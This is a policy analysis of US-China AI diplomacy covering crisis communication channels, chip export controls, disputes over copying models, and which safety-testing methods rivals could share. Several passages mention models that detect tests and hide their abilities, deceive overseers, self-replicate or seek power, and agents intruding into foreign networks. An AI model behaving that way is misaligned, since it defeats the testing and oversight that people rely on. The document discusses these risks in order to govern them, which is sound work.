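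The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep their distance, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and provided signals for commanders to explain what they were about to do. A captain who saw a gun turn towards him therefore knew that the other ship was breaking a rule. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents, mostly out of public view.

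A comparable rule for AI would help Chinese investigators in the water ministry case. If both countries required companies to keep agents in training off foreign government networks, an intrusion would be a recognisable breach of procedure, and China could ask Washington to act on it. At present, China has to infer the intention from the intrusion itself. An agent would still be harder to identify than a warship, whose flag a captain can see, because it can enter through a rented computer in a third country.

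The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle much more routine messages. Their staff work around the clock and send notices in fixed formats, for instance before a missile test, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. Elmgren and Koh write that a State Department official heads the American centre and a senior military officer, traditionally from the air force, is the deputy. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

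#### What went wrong between Washington and Beijing

In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing in China. The Beijing-Washington hotline was working, but calls on it went unanswered, as they had after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed American territory.

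China's leaders may need time to agree on a position before any official dares to speak. They have also used silence to show displeasure. Many Chinese strategists suspect that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China. If so, a line that works well supports an activity that Beijing wants to stop. The Soviet navy sailed near American coasts and allies, so the Soviet Union had more to gain from mutual rules.

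AI might be a better subject in this respect, because Chinese companies run agents too. If one of those agents broke into an American bank, Beijing would want Washington to believe what it said about the incident. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard against China demanding concessions for taking part is for both countries to perceive roughly equal risk. That balance could shift if one country deployed far more agents abroad, because the other would then mostly receive warnings and rarely need to send any.

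They also recommend civilian hosts, arguing that military institutions are more sensitive to political shocks. The record only partly supports this. The Pentagon has operated the American end of the Moscow hotline, and it worked. When China retaliated for Pelosi's visit in 2022, it suspended talks on climate change and drug trafficking as well as military ones. Civilian officials can also ignore a call, and those who work mainly on trade have a new reason to whenever tariffs rise.

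Godek and Elmgren see a more hopeful US-China precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see a practical or strategic benefit. But China also cancelled those meetings in 2022, and they didn't resume until 2024. The precedent shows that talks can recover after a political crisis, but it is less useful as a model for a channel that has to work during one.

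The successful Cold War arrangements had routine traffic, trained staff and written procedures, and both governments wanted to be understood. The first three are fairly cheap to set up, but there is no public evidence of any of them yet for the AI channel. Routine use would also give an early sign of trouble, because each country would notice before an emergency if the other stopped answering weekly test messages.

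### Are the talks a stalling tactic or a show?

Some critics think that Beijing talks about AI to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi's emphasis on strategic stability in May seemed designed to extend the trade truce, give China more time and strategic space, and head off new tariffs and export controls. That argument concerns Chinese diplomacy as a whole, but talks on AI could serve the same purpose. For example, an American official who wants to restrict a Chinese company may be told that the timing is bad because a summit is coming.

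Stalling works only if the other side holds something back while it waits. The United States tightened its rules on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the dialogue didn't prevent that restriction, though it might have delayed or softened others. An incident channel is also a poor way to slow a rival, since it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. Elmgren and Koh consider a voluntary channel one of the least burdensome instruments available to either government.

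The long wait between May and September isn't good evidence of stalling either. The Asia Society expected anything beyond an exchange of views to take at least one to two years, because several agencies in each country claim responsibility for the subject and none has both technical knowledge and authority. Deliberate delay by the Chinese government would have looked much the same from outside as an internal argument about which ministry to send.

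The suspicion that the talks are for show is harder to dismiss. A dialogue lets both presidents appear responsible while giving up almost nothing. In September the two governments announced a channel without saying which incidents it would cover or who would run it. People who believe a hotline exists may also worry less about companies that take two months to report an accident.

Supporters of the talks mostly reply that the danger doesn't depend on the negotiators' motives. The Center for American Progress (2026) concedes that, given the mistrust, talking to China about loss of control "might seem a fool's errand", but argues that recent incidents with rogue AI make the discussion urgent. A commentator named Teng told China Daily, "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after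 the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News).

These are good reasons to want a channel, but they don't show that the governments are building one. Showing that would take a staffed office in each country, a published threshold for sending alerts and a joint exercise. A message about a real accident that was embarrassing but harmless would be even stronger evidence, because the sender would have chosen to disclose something it could have kept secret.

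## Whether talks can survive chip controls and copying disputes

While American and Chinese officials were setting up a communication line for AI warnings, both governments kept restricting each other's AI industries, and sometimes the same people did both. In November 2026 the US Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks with Beijing, helped write a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

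### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may sell to China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips there. BIS now ranks chips mainly by total processing performance, a score that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Controls on data-centre chips start at a score of 4,800 and also cover some lower-scoring chips that have high performance for their area.

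The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, but Washington claims authority over them because TSMC uses American technology to do it.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the score of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. He didn't allow sales of Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips, and H200 buyers still needed licences. The Commerce Department reportedly issued some, but by May 2026 no H200s had reportedly reached China because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, AsiaOne reports.

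#### Chips that never enter China

Controls on chip shipments don't stop anyone from using the chips remotely. For example, a Chinese company that can't import Blackwell chips can rent 5,000 of them in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet, train a model there and download it.

The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, then took 18 months to replace them. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

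The new rule covers rented computing as well as shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, describes the main requirements:

- **Data centres with Chinese customers.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. The limit is a combined score of 12 million. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings.
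- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions.
- **Five countries.** Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement.

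About 760 H200s are enough to reach the limit of twelve million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has more than 100 times that capacity. The limit would therefore affect most serious efforts to train frontier models, but the rule exempts the systems of online shops and social media companies. How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether exporters can find out who the real customers are.

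### The dispute over copied models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a laboratory make up for some of the compute it lacks. The laboratory still has to pay for training, but it can skip much of the experimentation that went into the stronger model. American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way, and they don't officially serve users in China. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that Chinese researchers reach American models through intermediaries abroad. A single question looks like ordinary use, so a company can detect the copying only from patterns across many accounts.

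In April 2026 the US government accused China of distilling American models on a large scale. CSIS notes that three major American developers had reported such attacks. The dispute escalated before Xi's September visit to Washington. Within a few weeks, the Trump administration accused Chinese AI companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation and threatened sanctions, while Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

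Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. Someone who distils a model gets only its answers, usually after paying for them, whereas stealing the weights would give them the model itself. Laboratories also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the method isn't inherently suspect. Large-scale breaches of the terms of use still harm the developer.

Distillation also creates a safety problem, because a laboratory that collects only useful answers can copy a model's programming skill without copying its refusal to write malicious software. The two governments could discuss that problem even if they never agreed on whether distillation is theft.

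### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would include the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, central government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

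AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek could keep answering questions from a bank in Brazil, but it would need permission to install a model with restricted technology on the bank's own computers. Technology that is already public, for instance through open-source releases, is exempt. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, although the ministry was taking public comments on the draft until 15 November.

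China's commerce ministry said one aim of its proposed revision to export controls was to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But the controls also cover solar technology, which would be of little use to terrorists, so protecting Chinese industry is probably another aim.

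The United States has also used export controls for safety. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Washington restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from public use until the government lifted the restriction on it. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as a setback to stable American governance of AI. According to MacCarthy, American officials had suspected that users in China might use the models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States. The government can't easily separate its safety policy from its policy towards China when it applies both in the same order.

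### Whether to link controls to the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the risk talks, which they don't see as a negotiation. If China shows American experts a better test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, both countries are safer, so neither needs a concession in return. A trade, such as better chips for Chinese limits on open models, would give each side a reason to withhold safety measures until the other offered enough for them. They also warn Washington not to use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, since Beijing would see that as another form of export control.

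People who favour stricter controls often think the controls make talks possible. They argue that a country well ahead can delay a model for testing, or accept a small limit, without losing its lead, and that the country behind has a reason to talk because it can't count on winning. Bessent makes the second point when he says China discusses AI only because the United States leads. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to keep the lead as large as possible, and says that even an escalation wouldn't rule out cooperation on safety. He would like the talks to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But he agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks shouldn't cover export controls.

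Chinese officials and commentators often argue that chip controls destroy the trust cooperation needs. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman said that such measures "run counter to the common understandings" between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). In October 2025 the two sides pledged in Busan to avoid steps the other would consider a major escalation, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Part of the Chinese argument is that Beijing has less reason to rely on an American promise about AI if Washington breaks pledges like this one when convenient.

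A country that is openly trying to slow Chinese AI will find it hard to persuade China that a proposed safety limit has another purpose. Even if the leading country considers a slowdown prudent, the country behind can see it as a way to keep it behind. When American AI companies called in September for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, the idea "did not go over well in China", NPR reports.

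Beijing objects to American "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning rules that bind companies in other countries, but it has weakened its case by adopting similar rules. Its rare earth controls of October 2025, which it later suspended, also covered some goods made abroad.

### What happened to the talks

If US controls made cooperation impossible, we would expect them to have led China to cancel talks. The table lists the main measures and what happened next.

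| Date | Measure | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US introduces the chip controls | Biden and Xi meet five weeks later |
| October 2023 | US tightens them | Biden and Xi agree to AI talks four weeks later |
| April 2026 | US accuses China of large-scale distillation | Trump and Xi agree to AI talks in May |
| June 2026 | US restricts foreign access to Anthropic's best models | AI talks expected by July slip to September |
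| September 2026 | US threatens sanctions over distillation | Officials hold the AI talks, and the presidents approve an incident channel |
| October 2026 | China drafts its own AI export controls | Trump and Xi still meet in November |
| November 2026 | US restricts rented computing | Trump and Xi meet three days later, but neither government announces a separate round of AI talks |

China didn't publicly cancel AI talks over any of these measures. The talks were delayed in the summer of 2026 reportedly because Chinese officials were still deciding which ministries to send. At the May summit, the two governments in practice kept AI talks separate from chip controls. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they hadn't discussed the controls at all.

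The week of the Shenzhen meeting is the clearest test, because the new US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips was serious and its timing was provocative. On Tuesday 17 November, the day after Washington announced the rule, China's commerce ministry said it departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They talked for an hour on Thursday, and on Friday Bessent announced the understanding about humans and military decisions.

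These events count against the strongest form of the Chinese argument, but they are weaker evidence that controls are harmless. Washington presumably avoided measures it expected to end the talks, so the table may contain only those that both sides could tolerate. In December 2025, for example, the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. According to CSIS, officials were worried about the trade deal.

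That deal also gave both leaders a reason unrelated to AI to meet in Shenzhen. Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Global Times reported that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations. Trade interests may therefore have protected the AI talks.

No November round has been announced, which fits the Chinese argument best. Anger about the chip rule could explain this, but so could slow preparations.

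#### A summit that survived and a channel that didn't

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated under much greater strain in 1972. On 8 May President Nixon announced that American forces would mine the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, although he was due in Moscow two weeks later. American bombs had already hit Soviet merchant ships there. The Soviet leaders protested but still received him. By 26 May the two countries had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles and missile defences. Western export controls on computers and other technology remained in force throughout.

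Technology controls evidently don't prevent rivals from agreeing even to limit weapons. But Soviet leaders had spent more than two years negotiating the missile agreements and badly wanted them. China would lose much less by walking away from an AI channel that has no published rules or staff.

Talks between China and the United States most obviously failed in 2022, when Beijing cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that as Washington worked to restore contact, American participants in track two talks suggested what renewed talks might cover and at what level. Officials then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to resume the military dialogue.

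China also suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Both times, Beijing broke off talks over Taiwan, which it considers a question of sovereignty. But it has answered chip controls mostly with protests and controls of its own. A crisis over Taiwan may therefore threaten the AI channel more than another chip rule would.

#### How much trust each kind of cooperation needs

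The three positions conflict less once we ask what kind of cooperation each is about. Two governments can exchange warnings while each tries to damage the other's chip industry, because both want to know whether a break-in was an accident. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice suits this kind of exchange, but it works less well for a limit on developers' compute, because the two sides would be negotiating over the same chips that Washington is trying to withhold.

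In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which is how much worse each side thinks it is to lose than to win. Controls also affect both of these quantities. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If controls increase the lead to 0.3 but the resentment they cause increases enmity to 0.6, the safety level is still 0.5. Controls would make the race safer if they caused less resentment than this, and more dangerous if they caused more. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument that a lead allows the leader to be careful is incomplete without an estimate of how China reacts to being held back.

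### Side effects on safety

#### Slower Chinese progress

Chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls, according to AsiaOne's October report. This delay helps if people use it to reduce risks. For example, when an American laboratory finds that its new model can break into hospital computers, hospitals may have some months to fix the flaws before a Chinese company publishes a free model with the same ability.

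Chinese hospitals may not get that help. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing software with Mythos, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing fears being left exposed to American hacking tools it can't use for its own defence. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to back rules on misuse and crisis communication. Her argument gives some support to the view that an American lead encourages talks. But Mythos also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, so the same lead can also make China more eager to develop the dangerous ability itself.

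A chip shortage could also lead Chinese laboratories to cut safety tests, which use compute without making a model more attractive to customers. This risk is plausible but undocumented.

#### Chinese self-sufficiency in chips

Nvidia and other opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, Washington will lose its influence over Chinese compute and any chance of using American chips to check compliance with an agreement.

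The H200 decision partly tested this argument, and the result was awkward for both sides. Beijing held up purchases of the chips after Washington allowed them, whereas opponents of controls would expect China to buy more. Lee describes a dispute between officials who want faster AI development and security officials who accept American chips only as a stopgap. China's push for self-sufficiency began before 2022, but years of controls have presumably strengthened the security officials' case, and one relaxation that Washington could reverse at any time wasn't enough to weaken it. Loosening the controls now may therefore do little to restore China's dependence on American chips.

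Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, controls will remain effective for some time, but they are a poor foundation for an arrangement meant to last for decades.

#### Less foreign knowledge of Chinese AI

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreigners can run the model on their own computers, test it for dangerous abilities and examine how it works inside. With a closed model, they can only ask it questions, and the developer can block them.

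Beijing is moving towards closing its most capable models, according to MacCarthy, partly because it fears the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the best models. The October draft is milder, since it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

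The American rule on rented computing may also leave outsiders with less information. A data-centre operator in Malaysia knows roughly how much compute its Chinese customer uses and when. If the customer moves its training to Inner Mongolia, foreign analysts have to estimate its compute by counting cooling towers on satellite images. How much information the American government would lose is unclear, because an operator doesn't necessarily know what its customers are training, and licence applications could give officials more information than they have now.

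Closed models have a safety advantage because their developers can still withdraw them. But if China closes its best models, American officials will have to judge their dangers from limited tests and Chinese assurances, at a time when chip controls give those officials more reason to doubt the assurances.

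## Sharing safety knowledge without strengthening a rival

American and Chinese officials expect to exchange methods for testing AI models before release, while each government tries to keep valuable technology away from the other. These two aims can conflict. If an American laboratory explains how it stops a model from helping with a biological weapon, a Chinese laboratory may become safer, more competitive, or both.

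### How safety work can strengthen a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of making models behave as people want. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that the second one scores its answers higher. Developers use the method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, which customers pay for. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call such side effects "capability externalities".

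Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model, or they may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers to many kinds of question. Testers need to know tricks like this, but developers can also use them to build better products. A test that produces a score also lets anyone who wants the dangerous ability measure their progress towards it.

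Other safety knowledge has hardly any such side effects. A form for reporting accidents doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

### Four questions to ask about each subject

Bucknall and colleagues judge proposed cooperation between rivals by four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI in the world, including abilities that one side would rather have to itself.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
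- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas of technical work.

| Area | More powerful AI | Gain for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
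| **Shared standards** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods are good candidates for sharing because they confirm a claim about a system without improving it. A tool that shows how much compute a company used to train a model doesn't make the model better. But engineers might have to reveal details of their chips to design the tool, and one side could build in a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

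Shared standards carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident. That also limits what anyone can learn from them. Their main benefit is that both countries do things the same way, so an official in Beijing can understand an American incident report. Countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, though Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception.

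Some kinds of infrastructure are much more sensitive to share than others. A jointly owned computing cluster could be used to train a harmful model as easily as to run safety experiments. Software for running tests is much less sensitive, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its own.

Some safety evaluations are riskier to share than others. A test for biased answers reveals little that matters to national security, but a good test of bioweapon skills contains specialists' knowledge of which steps are difficult. Joint testing is riskier than sharing a method because it may give the rival access to the model itself.

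Alignment research, which aims to make models follow people's intentions, isn't one of the four areas, and some of it would be a poor choice for sharing by the same criteria. A better version of learning from human feedback would improve models everywhere, and a lagging laboratory would probably gain more from a leader's advice than the leader would gain in return. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its overseers looks safer to share because it adds little to what the model can do, though a developer with a reliable one could trust its models with more work.

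These ratings are the researchers' judgments of the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so a subject could pass on all four counts because it is useless. RAND likewise suggested that it might be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. That would protect American technology but rule out much of the help that could make a Chinese model safer.

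### How the United States shared its warhead locks

American officials faced the same problem with permissive action links, locks that stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many warheads in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with few American guards nearby. President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons there in 1962. Washington also wanted the Soviet Union to lock its warheads, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a war.

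That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks publicly at an arms-control symposium in Michigan. The United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining a lock could reveal something about the bomb. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share the technology with China, for fear of teaching it too much about American weapons. After 2001, the same fear led the United States to give Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its weapons, but not the locks. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

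#### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American decisions about such technologies in a 2024 article, *Keep your enemies safer*. He argues that what governments shared depended on the complexity of the technology as well as a common fear of accidents. An expert can explain a simple device in a lecture, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Passing on those skills takes long contact between specialists, which makes it more likely that someone will reveal a secret. Governments are therefore more willing to share complex technology if their scientists already know each other well and have learned what they can safely discuss.

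The American and Soviet laboratories built such ties before the Cold War ended. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking compliance with a treaty. In 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to exchange information on warhead safety and security. American and Chinese weapons scientists had much less shared experience when Washington turned China down.

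Ding's explanation fits these cases, but there are few of them, and politics could explain some of the same decisions. By 1994 U.S. officials were less afraid of Russian strength than of Russia losing track of its warheads, and they had no comparable fear about China.

Sharing the locks also carried a possible risk besides revealing secrets, because a government that trusts its locks may feel safe spreading its weapons more widely or keeping more of them ready to fire. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation in their race model.

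For AI, Ding's distinction suggests starting with ideas that an expert can explain in an afternoon, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes files. Training a model to ask for approval reliably is closer to a skill learned through practice. A Chinese team might need to work alongside American engineers for weeks to learn it, and would see a good deal of their other work in that time.

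#### What happened to nuclear cooperation with China

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that nuclear cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on how to guard and account for nuclear material. The exchange ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

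Later cooperation concentrated on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme from 2014 to 2020 that included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work there. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, with NTI as one of the hosts.

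The accusations of theft ended the two countries' work on guarding nuclear material, even though both wanted to keep it from terrorists. An AI exchange on any subject could end the same way if one side suspected the other of using it to copy models.

### Where the two countries' concerns already overlap

Choosing a topic that is safe to share doesn't help if the other side has no interest in it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, looks for common interests in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The team sorted 430 passages from these documents. Two researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements through discussion.

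| Overlap | Risks | Types of governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users know too little about a system, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside experts and companies |
| **Moderate** | Fragile performance, bias, models nobody can explain, dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing, marking AI content, evaluations, simulated attacks |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, trials |

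The strong agreement is mostly on subjects few people would dispute, since no government wants unreliable AI. The subjects with moderate agreement are more useful for choosing what to discuss, because the two sides recognise the same problem but handle it differently.

American testers could explain how they measure the chemical weapons danger that AI adds, for example, without sharing any chemical recipes. Biden's executive order called for assessing how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese kind of test by refusing every question on a list and still help a skilled chemist with a problem that wasn't on it.

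The study has weaknesses as a guide to talks in 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't measure how consistently different people would sort the passages. Much of their American material came from the Biden order, which Trump revoked. The Trump administration kept testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, so the overlap on those dangers has probably lasted better than the overlap on bias.

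#### A research agenda from Singapore

Scientists from both countries have also drawn up a list of what they think needs research. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), after Singapore hosted a meeting that April. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition that July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

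Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent Western researchers on AI risk, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. CAICT and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, or from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

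The 2026 agenda covers four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures. The last became a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The contributors gave priority to three problems:

- **Misuse.** They want harder tests of hacking ability and faster repair of software flaws, along with better ways of measuring how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
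- **Open models.** Users can retrain a published model and strip out its safeguards, so developers need safeguards that survive retraining.
- **Models that undermine oversight.** Some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Testers need methods that work anyway.

A separate report on agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

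The United States and China can agree that a problem needs research and still be far from working on it together. A common standard for interrupting agents would do well on all four of Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, but testing an open model by deliberately retraining it for harm would do badly, because the test instructions would also show how to make the model dangerous.

### What an exchange of testing methods could include

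Suppose the two governments want to compare how they test whether a model helps a beginner grow a dangerous virus. One such test is an uplift study, in which testers give one group the model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. The table shows which parts of such a study the governments could exchange and which they would probably keep secret.

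| Part of the test | Exchange | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | The kind of attacker and the outcome to prevent | Intelligence about actual groups |
| **Study design** | Number of people, their training, time allowed, how experts grade them | Participants' names |
| **Tasks** | Practice tasks with a harmless organism | Tasks that reveal how to make a real weapon |
| **Effort** | Number of attempts, hours of work, types of tools | The most effective tricks for getting answers |
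| **Safeguards** | How often testers got past them | The exact wording that worked |
| **Results** | Whether the model crossed an agreed threshold | Full answers and the model itself |

Even the left-hand column would be useful. If 4 out of 40 people succeed without the model and 8 out of 40 succeed with it, the model appears to double the danger, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A team that has already made the mistake of testing too few people can warn the other team to recruit more.

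The line about effort matters because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried. Suppose a hacking model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate, while one who allows 20 and counts any success will report about 88%, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If American and Chinese testers don't tell each other how many attempts they allow, they could draw opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

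American and Chinese testers could check that their methods agree by running the same harmless tasks on a published model and comparing scores. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model. If the scores differed, the testers would know the difference came from their methods, and could look for the cause before arguing about anything more dangerous.

Even friendly countries would have reason to keep some safety evaluations secret. If the test questions become public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* expects that some evaluations will be classified and that scientists can standardise others for open international use.

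The hardest safety method to share is one for detecting when a model hides its abilities during tests. Both governments need such a method, since a model like this could fool either of them. But a good method might also bring out abilities that the developer didn't know about. The two sides could begin by exchanging descriptions of warning signs, such as a model doing worse whenever it recognises a test, and decide later whether to share techniques for drawing out the hidden abilities.

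### Who meets unofficially

Experts can try out such exchanges in track two talks, where nobody speaks for a government. Several groups meet regularly.

The US-based Safe AI Forum organises the **International Dialogues on AI Safety**, which bring together leading scientists. Participants have included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has also taken part, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which lists all four. At the first meeting, in 2023, participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

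In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: AI systems shouldn't copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers or regulators. Later that year, in Venice, they discussed how countries could verify claims about AI systems. They have since met in Shanghai and London.

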